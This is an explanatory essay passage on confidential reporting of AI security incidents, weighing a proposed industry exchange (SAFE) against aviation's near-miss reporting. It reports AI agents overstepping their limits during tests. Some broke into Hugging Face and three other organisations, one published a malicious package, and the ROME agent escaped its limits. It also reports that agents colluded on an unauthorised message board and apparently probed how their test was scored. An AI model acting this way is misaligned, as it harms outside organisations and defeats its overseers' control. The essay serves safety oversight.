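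On 4 August 2026, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) invited comments on the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a way for organisations to learn confidentially from AI security incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* reports that more than 120 technology organisations backed the proposal. They would share near misses as well as incidents, and no single company would control the findings. According to Cybersecurity Dive, members would have to meet deadlines, such as notifying customers within 72 hours.

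SAFE's members share information as organisations, so an engineer whose employer decides not to report an escape would still need another channel. A pilot, by contrast, can report to NASA even if her airline objects. SAFE may overcome companies' reluctance to talk to one another but do little to make employees more willing to speak up.

Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official who once reported his own airspace error to NASA, objects instead in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that SAFE has no neutral public body like NASA to receive reports and would admit governments only as observers. He also wants lessons to be public by default, even if reports are confidential, and does not think the company whose system failed should alone decide what is safe to publish.

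Justin Philip Flores, a reader who commented on the article, doubted that companies would report at all. He thought lawmakers would not want to offer them the limited immunity that pilots get by filing reports. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none existed.

### The break-ins of 2026

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) describes Anthropic's own cases. The date of OpenAI's disclosure below comes from Flores.

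| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The earliest of the badly configured tests in which Anthropic's models breached three real organisations |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its three breaches |
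| Early August | The UK's AI Security Institute reports that models from both companies had engaged in "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organisations |

OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect it to its own agents. Anthropic took up to about three months to discover its breaches, and according to Flores it did not examine its logs until OpenAI's disclosure. If he is right, nobody at Anthropic could have reported the breaches in April, even through a perfectly safe channel, because nobody knew about them.

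By his account, Anthropic found its breaches because another company described a similar one. If a shared channel had carried a report of an earlier near miss, it might have prompted the same search and led both companies to repair their test environments before July.

A possible example is an agent called ROME, which, according to Flores, escaped its limits while Alibaba was training it. Flores was writing from memory in a comment, so the details need some caution. A firewall caught the agent, and the team first assumed an ordinary security problem. They identified their own agent as the cause only after matching the firewall's records with those of the training run. They described the episode briefly in a long research paper, and the press did not notice for months. Alibaba's researchers were evidently willing to tell people, but they had nobody whose job was to recognise the warning and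 send it to every company running similar agents, as NASA's analysts do for pilots.

A channel might also have helped during the four days between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's discovery. Hugging Face could have sent technical traces of the attack to every major AI developer and asked each to search its logs. That could have identified the agents a few days sooner, though the attack was already over.

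In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. Like the radar tracks near Washington, these messages recorded the danger without anyone having to speak up, but they could serve as a warning only if someone read them in time.

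The agents could in principle have warned someone. About 500 of them did not join the attack on Hugging Face, and a message from one of these might have alerted people sooner. In September 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, set up a hotline for reports from AI systems. An AI system has no job to lose, but keeping its report anonymous would be hard because its developer can usually read what it writes. The recipient would have to work out whether the report came from an AI system and whether it was true. An agent in a sealed test could also reach an outside hotline only if the developer provided a connection or the agent broke out.

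### How well the aviation model fits

Pilots mostly report events they can recognise, such as flying at the wrong altitude. A drone flying too high and an AI agent escaping from a test are similarly easy to recognise. Other AI warnings are harder to define. Wei and Heim (2025) note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that models may develop unexpected abilities after release, leading to kinds of incident that nobody anticipated. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs across many copies of a model counts as one incident or many. A security specialist quoted by Infosecurity Magazine says that agents' failures often cannot be repeated exactly and have no simple fix, which makes them harder to describe to another company than a faulty part.

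Aviation also has thousands of people making similar mistakes in similar aircraft, so analysts can spot patterns and hide individual cases among many others. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, but many more organisations use agents built on them and could form a larger group of reporters. If a hospital's agent and a bank's agent both ignored an instruction not to delete files, the two organisations could usefully compare reports, even if neither knew how the model worked.

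Frontier AI companies are the hardest to disguise because there are so few of them. In July, a report that a large group of agents had broken into a well-known model host would have identified the incident even with every name removed. One freight railway left C3RS partly because it feared being recognised in de-identified data, and AI companies have closer rivals and more valuable secrets. The organisation receiving reports could avoid some of this risk by describing the weakness instead of the event. For instance, one of Anthropic's models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. The receiver could advise developers to check whether their sealed tests can upload software to public sites, without revealing whose test had done so.

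A suitable organization to receive the reports might be easier to create. It would need to be independent of the developers, have no power to fine them, and employ people who understand how AI systems fail. Accascina mentions the OECD and United Nations bodies as possible partners for SAFE, though he does not propose giving them the confidential reports. Reading reports also costs money. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that America's mandatory reporting system for cyber incidents would cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be larger.

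The comparison is weakest on incentives. AI researchers do not need a licence to do their work, so no regulator can offer them anything like the FAA's waiver. A government could reduce the fine of a company that promptly reported a near miss, but that would reward the company. The engineer who noticed the near miss would still depend on her employer not to punish her, as railway workers do.
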